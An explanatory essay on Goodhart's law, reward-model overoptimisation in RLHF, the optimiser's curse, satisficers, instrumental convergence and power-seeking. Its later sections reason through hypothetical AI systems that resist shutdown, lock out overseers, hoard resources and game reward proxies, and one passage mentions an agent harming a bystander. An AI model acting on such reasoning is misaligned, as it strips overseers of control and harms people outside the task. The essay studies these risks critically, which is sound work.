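*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) showed that putting every feature people care about into the objective may not be enough to protect all of those features. The paper considers proxies that rise with every feature but weigh the features differently. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Its budget is fixed, so it can serve more meals by buying cheaper ingredients.

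Cross and colleagues proved that for every state in which no feature can rise unless another falls, there is a proxy of this kind that ranks that state highest. In the restaurant, one such state has the largest possible number of meals and no customer satisfaction, so an AI could value satisfaction and still sacrifice it completely.

The proof shows that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. In the example of happiness and beauty, where the proxy is *x* + *wy* and the correct value of *w* is 1, beauty disappears completely only if *w* is one nineteenth or less. If *w* is one half, the optimiser ends with 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, for a true utility of 6.47, only slightly below the best possible 6.64. If *w* is one tenth, true utility is about 5.05.

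Beauty survives such large errors because each additional unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. If every unit of happiness required giving up exactly one unit of beauty, any weight on beauty below 1 would eliminate it. Cross and colleagues likewise stress that their result depends heavily on which combinations of features are possible.

### Do the conditions hold in practice?

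The models assume that an objective leaves something out or weighs it wrongly. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games. But many AI systems are not trained on a written list of features. A reward model learns from human judgements, and judges can respond to anything they notice about an answer. Such a score mainly leaves out what the judges cannot see or do not check, so those things are most at risk of being sacrificed. Errors in the features that the score does measure are a different problem.

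The models also assume that all features compete for resources, which is often only partly true. Wang and Huang (2026) studied an AI system that divides a fixed amount of effort between several qualities of its work, only some of which its evaluators measure, in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They adapted a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect tasks that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang note that effort spent on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one. For example, more careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Such overlap reduces the neglect of the unmeasured quality but does not remove it unless the two qualities always go together.

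In Wang and Huang's model, the system may give some weight to its designers' true goal as well as to the evaluation. Suppose two qualities matter equally, evaluators measure only one, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Total quality is highest when effort is split equally. If the system gives equal weight to the evaluation and the true goal, it spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. If it gave weight only to the evaluation, it would spend nothing on the unmeasured quality, and the total would be 29% below. Partly sharing the designers' goal can therefore prevent most of the loss. It may not prevent complete neglect if the first bit of effort on the unmeasured quality achieves little.

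Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, because evaluators have to check how the tools work together as well as individually. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If spending on evaluation does not keep up with the number of pairs that matter, evaluators will cover a shrinking share of what the system does. This prediction comes from a model rather than measurements, and they suggest testing it by giving the same AI system different numbers of tools.

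Uncertainty might make an optimiser more careful. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a LessWrong post, argues that Russell's observation would apply only to a system that knew its environment perfectly. A very intelligent paperclip maker would know that it might have missed something, such as undiscovered physics or a distant rival, so it would put off irreversible steps and spend its time learning. The post accepts that this probably would not make humans more likely to survive, because the system could store human DNA in case it needed people later. One commenter replied that the argument shows only that a system could be cautious, and that even a cautious one might fail a little later. Another suggested that a system seeking to learn more might start by taking a large share of the Earth's resources to build a telescope.

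Neth's analysis partly supports the commenters. His results still hold if each number stands for the expected amount of a feature instead of a known amount. Uncertainty gives an optimiser a reason to keep something that might be useful for its proxy, but no reason to keep something merely because people value it.

The theorems about incomplete proxies describe the state that an optimiser approaches in the long run, but not how quickly the harm would arrive. Neth points out that nobody can say how long this takes without further assumptions about how the optimiser works. The proxy might improve people's lives for decades first, or it might do harm from the start. In the meantime, people might change the proxy or switch the system off. Other events might also interfere, which the models leave out by assuming that every change in the world comes from the optimiser. Neth accepts that an optimiser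 with too little control might never push the missing features to their minimum, but he thinks relying on this would be unwise.

The models also simplify the world in a way that matters for the largest risks. *Extinction Risks from AI* says that a model built to test the argument that extreme optimisation would kill everyone cannot treat concepts such as "human" and "happy" as basic ingredients, because much of the difficulty lies in defining them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, happiness can be one of the numbers, and an optimiser set to raise that number raises real happiness. The model therefore shows what could happen to the things a goal leaves out, but assumes that the goal describes everything else correctly.

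## Does overshoot still happen when the goal is right on average?

An objective can include everything people care about and still score individual options wrongly. Even if the scores are right on average, the highest of many is probably too high, because picking the highest favours options that were overrated.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. In their simplest example, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing.

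The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30 options it is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. It shrinks if the options differ in value, because the best one then needs less luck to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's figures, which came from a faulty simulation, but this pattern remained.

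In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the analyst moves each estimate towards what is known about such options in general, and moves noisier estimates further. If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction lowers the analyst's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. A paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's, which *The optimizer's curse* (2026) looks back on, also used Bayesian analysis.

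When some estimates are much noisier than others, the action with the highest estimate can be a bad choice. Suppose five actions would each gain $10, and an agent's estimates of them are typically wrong by $2. Another five would each lose $20, and its estimates of those are typically wrong by $100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but an agent that picks the highest will pick a losing action about nine times in ten, because at least one of the five noisier estimates is usually well above $10. It loses about $17 on average, while picking at random would lose only $5.

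### A score of 4 that is worth 2

The simplest model of a noisy proxy is *M* = *G* + error, where *M* is the proxy score and *G* is the true utility. Suppose *G* and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option that scores 4 then has an expected true utility of 2, because *G* and the error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average.

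Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both averages are zero, it reduces to:

expected *G* = *M* × variance of *G* ÷ (variance of *G* + variance of the error)

If the error has three times the variance of *G*, an option with a score of 4 has an expected true utility of only 1. But expected true utility is always a positive fraction of the score, so it rises as the score rises. With equal variances, the best-scoring option out of 1,000 has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true utility of about 2.3. Choosing by a perfect measure would raise that average true utility to about 3.2. The chosen option's true utility therefore falls short of its score on average, but selecting by score still helps, and an optimiser never overshoots however many options it tries.

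### Goodhart's Curse and the four kinds of failure

Yudkowsky combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result *Goodhart's Curse*. An optimiser that pursues a proxy tends to select options where the proxy overstates true utility. A more powerful optimiser can search more options and so find smaller flaws in the proxy.

Smith and Winkler's analyst can reduce errors by gathering evidence. In Yudkowsky's version, some of the errors are mistakes in how people defined the goal, and an AI would not correct those by learning more about the world. A Bayesian correction may also fail, because if it underestimates the noise for some strange kind of option, a wide enough search will find options of that kind. But Yudkowsky did not give exact conditions for when his idea applies, and the normal model above shows that selecting for errors does not always do harm.

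*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting a high score also selects a lucky error | The top essay out of a thousand is probably worse than its mark |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship fails | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows for |
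| Causal | Acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal | A developer builds many windmills in a windy place, and they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the measure | Officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four kinds of failure and call one of them, regressional failure, unavoidable, because selecting for a high score on any inexact measure also selects for errors in the measure. It is also the only one of the four that occurs in the model with independent errors. The machine that makes people smile by paralysing their faces is an example of another kind, extremal failure.

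### When extreme errors are common

The normal model is reassuring partly because very large errors are rare in it. A distribution is *light-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value falls at least exponentially fast as that value grows, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, which is why a single day can matter more to an investor than the rest of the year.

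A made-up example shows the difference this makes. Half of all options are good, with a true utility of 1, and half are bad, with a true utility of 0. An optimiser picks at random from the options that score above some threshold. The table gives the chance that it picks a good one, for three kinds of error:

- normal errors with a standard deviation of 1
- exponential errors, which exceed *x* with probability *e*^(−*x*)
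- power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed and exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*³ (for *x* of at least 1)

| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

The exponential and power-law errors do not average to zero, but subtracting their average from every score would fix that without changing which options score highest.

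With power-law errors, the optimiser overshoots. To score above 100, a good option needs an error above 99 and a bad one needs an error above 100. Power-law errors above 99 are only slightly more common than those above 100, so being good gives hardly any advantage. With normal errors, an error above 100 is far rarer than one above 99, and being good matters more as the score rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same patterns when true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, expected true utility levels off, and selecting harder neither helps nor harms. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls sharply, eventually returning to the level of an option picked at random but not dropping below it. People therefore lose what moderate selection would have gained them, but nothing more.

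A high correlation between the measure and the goal gives less protection than it seems to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.99, it can be counterproductive to select more narrowly than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to heavy-tailed errors. Such errors do no harm if true utility has an even heavier tail, because the highest scores then come mostly from options that really are outstanding. In that case, the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

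### When the errors depend on the goal

So far the errors have been independent of true utility. In practice, a scorer may judge some options much better than others, and then even light-tailed errors can cause overshoot. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about every option worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the options in between, its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.

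Options that score above 1 have an average true utility of about 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only about 0.32. Options truly worth more than 4 are so rare that most of the top scores belong to middling options whose errors raised their scores. Under extreme selection, the average climbs back towards 1 but never exceeds it, because the best of the middling options need slightly smaller errors to score as high. Kwa and colleagues say instead that the average approaches zero. Without errors, it would keep rising without limit.

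El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the result can be far worse, with expected true utility falling without limit as selection gets harder. In their worst case, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true utility, so checking only those two properties would not reveal the problem. But extreme errors are more common for worse options, and there is no limit to how bad an option can be.

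Suppose that almost all options are worth 0 and have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. One option in a million is a disaster worth −1,000, and disasters have the power-law errors from the table. About one in 30 billion of the options that score above 4 is a disaster, but practically all of those that score above 10 are, because a normal error almost never reaches 10, while a power-law error occasionally exceeds 1,010. An optimiser would have to try about a million billion options to find a score above 10, so somebody who tested it with a weaker search would see only improvement.

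The theorem proves that a proxy can be right on average and still lead to unlimited harm, but not that any real proxy has the kind of errors this requires. Those errors would have to be most extreme for the worst outcomes, and the optimiser would have to be able to reach those outcomes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, showed that dependence between true utility and the proxy's error does not always matter so much. If the two are jointly normal and true utility varies more than the error, harder selection keeps raising true utility even when they are correlated. The paper also gives a heavy-tailed example where selection drives true utility to its minimum. In that example the average error is larger for worse options, so the proxy systematically favours bad options and is not really right on average.

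Errors can also arise when an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose between versions of the system underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while another version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe this simple simulation as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real recommender systems.

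### Reward models and KL divergence

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and developers train a reward model on these comparisons. They then use the reward model's scores to train the language model, because they cannot ask a person to judge every answer that the language model produces in training.

The reward model learns from a limited sample of answers, mostly typical of what the language model wrote before training. As training changes the answers, the reward model's scores may become less reliable. Developers therefore track how far the language model has moved from its starting behaviour, usually with KL divergence. If an answer *x* had probability *Q*(*x*) before training and has probability *P*(*x*) afterwards, the KL divergence is the sum of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over all possible answers. It is zero if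 nothing has changed. If a model used to give a certain answer one time in a hundred and now always gives it, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The standard formula for the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

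### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how true utility changes as optimisation pressure increases. Asking people for enough judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as true utility. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

1. The gold model compared pairs of answers from a language model, producing 100,000 judgements.
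2. The researchers used 90% of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning.
4. They tracked the proxy score and the gold score as the language model moved away from its starting behaviour.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

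- best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β how quickly they wear off. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it returns to its starting level. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

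Larger reward models reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

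Independent normal errors cannot explain these results, because with such errors true utility never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the results mostly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimisation then produces answers that are much too long. By this account, the reward models were good only in ordinary conditions, which is a different fault from being noisy but right on average.

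A fall in the gold score means another reward model rated the answers lower. The experiment did not measure harm to anybody. It also left out a source of error that may matter more when real people judge the answers, since they sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their curves to more capable systems, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

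### Later tests

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this does not prevent overshoot. GPT-4 judged which answers were better, and the share of comparisons that the trained models won followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

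Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one after repeating the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score reached by best-of-*n* sampling grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is so slow that, if the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

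Their theory also gives developers a rule for how far to optimise. The KL divergence they allow should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going further risks overshoot, and stopping sooner wastes some of the data. The square-root rule held for three sizes of proxy, and also when random noise reversed a third of the gold model's judgements, but a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judges or by training a language model against the proxies.

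Developers can also collect new comparisons as the answers change and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds should raise the final gold score by β*d* ln *k*, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also reports that retraining slows overshoot but the gains diminish.

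### When a KL penalty fails

In RLHF, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, hoping to keep the language model close to behaviour that the reward model can judge. In the gold-model experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model has heavy-tailed errors. A system can then raise its average reward without limit while barely changing its behaviour, by very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous reward.

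Suppose the chance that an answer's reward exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³, as with the power-law errors earlier. A system could raise its average reward by at least 10 if one answer in a hundred scored above 1,000, which would take a KL divergence of about 0.15. It could do the same if one answer in 100,000 scored above a million, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If rewards had an exponential tail instead, both strategies would need a KL divergence of about 10, so the penalty would work as intended.

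When the enormous rewards are errors, nearly all the system's answers are as good as before, and the rare exceptions need not be any better. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but they mean only that the system ends up no more useful than it was before training. They also point out that many other strategies earn a high reward, and that training may well arrive at one of those instead. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

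To find out which case is realistic, they examined two publicly available reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also used an algorithm to search for text with unusually high reward. If one answer in a hundred had been replaced with the best text it found, the average reward would have risen by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is weak evidence about the reward models in use now, because the two models were small even by 2024 standards and the search covered a tiny part of all possible text.

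The finding does not explain why the gold scores fell in OpenAI's experiment. They should not have fallen if errors in reward models are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there probably depended on true utility, because answers with large errors may also have features that people dislike. They also mention that the errors in OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than those in the public ones.

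Developers could prevent runaway rewards by capping them, but a cap can introduce a new error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different penalty, based on a measure called Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in the probability of rare answers. The paper proves that this penalty limits how far the reward can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, but this does not guarantee that the answers are good.

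### Why training misses its objective

Even if developers could write down an objective that was exactly right, a trained system would not satisfy it perfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* identifies three reasons for this:

- A network of limited size cannot represent the best possible behaviour exactly.
- Developers train it on a limited sample of situations. If most photographs of insects in the sample show leaves behind them, for instance, an image classifier may learn to look for leaves.
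- Training stops before it finds the best settings for the network.

Not all of these errors lead to overshoot. A network that is too small, or that stops training early, falls short of its objective, which in itself means less optimisation. A limited sample is more worrying because it changes the objective the system actually optimises. Training on the photographs rewards the classifier for detecting leaves, and more training may make it rely on leaves more.

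The paper also argues that harmful overshoot is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. Its reasoning is that human preferences are so complex that the errors can grow in many directions the proxy does not constrain, so they are unlikely to have a thinner tail than true utility.

That is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that errors are heavy-tailed. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem heavy-tailed, and developers can cap a reward even if it is. Heavy tails alone would not be enough for a catastrophe, because the proxy's largest overestimates would also have to fall on the worst outcomes.

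## Why would a limited goal be pursued to extremes?

Some goals, such as filling a cauldron, have a natural stopping point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof doesn't cover them, because it assumes a proxy that keeps rising as the optimiser puts more resources into it. Yet in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the enchanted broom keeps fetching water long after the cauldron is full.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave an explanation in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017). He imagined that the apprentice, Mickey Mouse in Disney's version, had written a program for the broom. The program gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. It predicts the average score for each available action, and the broom takes the best action the program finds.

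Soares identified two faults in this program. It leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry workshop, and it maximises the *expected* score. The broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because there might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If the broom is 99.9% sure, its expected score is 0.999, and any spare bucket that might raise this figure is worth fetching, so even the limited goal of filling one cauldron gives it no point at which to stop.

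### What is one more check worth?

Suppose each time the broom checks and tops up the cauldron, it cuts the remaining chance of failure by 90%. The last column of the table subtracts a made-up penalty of 0.0001 for the effort of each check.

| Checks | Chance that the cauldron is full | Gain from the latest check | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | | |
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
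| 2 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | −0.00001 |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | −0.000091 |

If effort carries no penalty, another check is always worth making. With a penalty included, the broom checks once and stops. Reducing the penalty delays this only a little, because each tenfold reduction justifies just one more check.

The broom would keep going if the effort each step took fell as fast as the benefit. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggested that something like this could happen to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it could build one self-copying space probe, it could get more resources with very little effort. It might then keep adding safeguards indefinitely, even though each improved its chances of achieving its goal less than the last.

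The kind of penalty also matters. Penalising the broom's own effort would not prevent a flood if flooding the workshop were easy, but a small penalty for the damage could be enough. All the extra checks together can add at most 0.001 to the expected score, so if the program treated a flooded workshop as even one five-hundredth as bad as an empty cauldron, the broom would have no reason to flood it for the sake of certainty. This small gain in certainty leads to extremes only when the objective includes almost no penalty for them.

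### "Exactly ten" and "good enough"

An agent told to make an exact number of something still has a reason to keep checking its work. Bostrom considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Making a thirty-third would not help, but the agent could keep testing whether the 32 met the specification. People who retell the example often leave out his condition that further tests must have no downside that matters to the agent.

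Protecting a result can raise the expected score too. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a superintelligence that wants only to paint one car red. It could use extra energy to make sure the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

A deadline helps more than an exact number. If the program scores the broom on whether the cauldron is full at noon, nothing the broom does after noon can change the score. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons make investing in infrastructure less worthwhile. The broom could still do a lot of damage before noon, and many useful goals, such as keeping a cauldron full, have no deadline.

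A system with many goals can't be fully satisfied if even one of them is open-ended. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person's need for oxygen is easily met, but the wish to make the world better is not. By the same reasoning, an AI would use all its spare resources on whichever of its goals remained unmet. But what counts as spare depends on its other goals, so if one of them is that people keep their homes, the land under those homes is not spare.

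Another approach is to build a *satisficer*, which accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that requires an expected total of nine paperclips, so being 90% sure that it has made ten is enough. A commenter noticed that it would also accept one chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips, because that gamble yields ten on average. Counting no more than nine paperclips towards the total makes the gamble almost worthless. However, a system that *maximises* this capped total would again keep checking that it had made enough.

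More fundamentally, the rule does not determine which acceptable plan the system will choose. Suppose the broom needs to be 90% sure of a full cauldron. Carrying buckets gives 95% and diverting a river gives 99.99%, so both plans pass. A broom that took the plan needing least work would probably use the buckets, but the rule itself gives no reason to avoid diverting the river. Researchers have proposed impact penalties and *quantilisers*, which choose at random from a range of good plans, partly to fill this gap.

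Armstrong himself worried that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. A commenter gave the example of Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten.

- As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target.
- As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it.

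Sally therefore has a reason to rewrite herself before the toss. She could get the same result by deciding in advance to refuse the nine, but Armstrong observed that she would then already be behaving like a maximiser. He concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very good way to rule this out. The example doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because Sally has to change only if she would otherwise miss her target, and a satisficer that can reach its target with a few buckets doesn't need to change.

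Yudkowsky and Soares argue more modestly in *Can we just make it lazy?* that a lazy AI might build a more driven one, just as a lazy person might create a hard-working servant if doing so were easy. For this to happen, building the other AI only has to be an easy way to get the job done, which becomes more plausible as systems get better at programming. Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, discussed an earlier version of the argument from Arbital, a wiki largely about AI alignment. He objected that adding this step to the original thought experiment piles speculation on speculation.

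### Why other people get in the way

So far, the broom has only done too much of its own job. The link from there to harming other people is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Steve Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it into a list of five things that would help an agent with almost any final goal:

- staying in operation
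- keeping its present goals
- becoming more intelligent
- improving its technology
- acquiring resources

Soares repeats Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is sent to buy milk and takes the safer of two routes. The robot has no fear of death, but it chooses the safer route because it can't fetch the milk if it is destroyed.

The same reasoning applies to people who might interfere. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Mickey will stop the broom before the cauldron is full. Locking him out would add almost 0.01 to the broom's expected score. This is about eleven times as much as the first check in the table adds, so the broom has a much stronger reason to lock him out than to make that check.

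People can also be harmed without interfering. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to chimpanzees, which are endangered because humans destroy their habitat for land and wood, even though hardly anybody wants to exterminate them and many people try to protect them. Bostrom likewise notes that human beings are certainly physical resources to a superintelligence, and possibly threats.

Bostrom qualified his claim. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. Intelligence can stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An agent might also change its goals to win the trust of others, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Bostrom expected that expansion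 would often take more resources than it was worth for agents without efficient technology, and that the same might be true for agents with equally powerful rivals.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To illustrate the proof with a simplified case, suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or go through a door and choose among three others. If the four states receive different scores at random, the highest is beyond the door three times out of four. For most possible goals, the agent therefore does better by avoiding the off switch, because that keeps more options open.

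Developers do not choose goals at random, though. Turner acknowledged this in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and extended the results to cases where only some goals are plausible and to many decision rules besides strict maximisation. He also wrote that nobody yet had a formal understanding of when seeking power in this sense takes power away from others.

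The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that this missing step is where the argument fails. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

The first does not imply the second, and the second does not imply the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

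Thorstad also criticises the method of counting states. Suppose we replace the single off state in the simplified case with ten harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. If all thirteen states are scored at random, a sheep-counting state will score highest ten times out of thirteen, so most goals favour giving up control. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to remove. But a sophisticated agent might see the ten states as much the same, in which case the prediction is wrong and the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

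This is a strong objection to the theorem as a forecast of behaviour, but it does not affect the calculation about Mickey and the door, which starts from one particular goal and so does not depend on how many other goals there might have been. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position. It concludes that instrumental convergence predicts little in the many situations where no option clearly gives an agent more power than the others, but predicts more about agents that have a chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

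### Must a capable system be a maximiser?

All the calculations so far assume a system that chooses whatever has the highest expected score. A well-known argument holds that any sufficiently advanced system will do this, because otherwise it would waste things it values. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one they like better. In this arrangement, which philosophers call a *money pump*, a trader could take them round the circle for ever, collecting a penny for each swap.

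According to the *coherence argument*, an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to losses like this. Advanced agents will not accept such losses, so they will be representable as maximisers. Thornley (2023) rejects the first step in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that no theorems prove it, although writers on AI safety often say they do.

One difficulty is that an agent may have no ranking of some options. Someone who cannot rank a week in the mountains against a week by the sea might swap the mountains for the sea, and then the sea for the same mountain holiday without breakfast, ending up worse off than they started. They can avoid this without ranking mountains and sea, by refusing anything worse than an option they have already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a formal rule, proposed by Petersen in 2023, that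 protects agents with incomplete preferences from trades like these, known as money pumps.

Even if the coherence argument worked, it would not show, as people often assume, that a system must pursue a limited goal to extremes. A broom that fills the cauldron, looks at it once and switches itself off is coherent if it values that sequence of events most. A system can therefore maximise something without maximising the chance of a full cauldron at everyone else's expense.

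AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that coherence arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence and goal-directedness in a system that is already somewhat goal-directed, though they don't show that an advanced AI must have either property. The pressure may be slight. Bostrom notes that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker. Working out the best action also takes time and computing power, so an agent may lose more than it gains by maximising.

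### Will developers build persistent systems anyway?

Training could produce an AI that pursues a limited goal to extremes, even if the goal does not logically require it. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that problems such as curing ageing will probably need a system that makes its own plans and persists when it meets obstacles. Developers will select for these qualities because they want the problems solved. A system that has learned to get round many unforeseen obstacles may well treat a person who can switch it off as another obstacle.

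This is a good reason to expect persistence before a task is finished, but a weaker reason to expect endless checking afterwards. A scientist may work on a vaccine for ten years without wanting to spend the next ten confirming that it exists, and a company that pays for computing time doesn't want to fund needless checking either.

Crawford similarly objects that nobody gains from a paperclip factory that verifies the same paperclips over and over, and that building fortresses round a machine would be a terrible investment. He expects companies to build systems that account for return on investment. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the profit motive works against restraint, because customers will not want an AI that is lazy about their requests.

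Both sides may be right, because they are considering different problems. A company has good reason to make its system save electricity, because the company pays for it. It has less reason to make the system avoid harming people who are neither its customers nor able to sue it. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation wasted nothing its user was paying for. Competition therefore probably discourages systems from endlessly re-testing paperclips, but protects bystanders much less.

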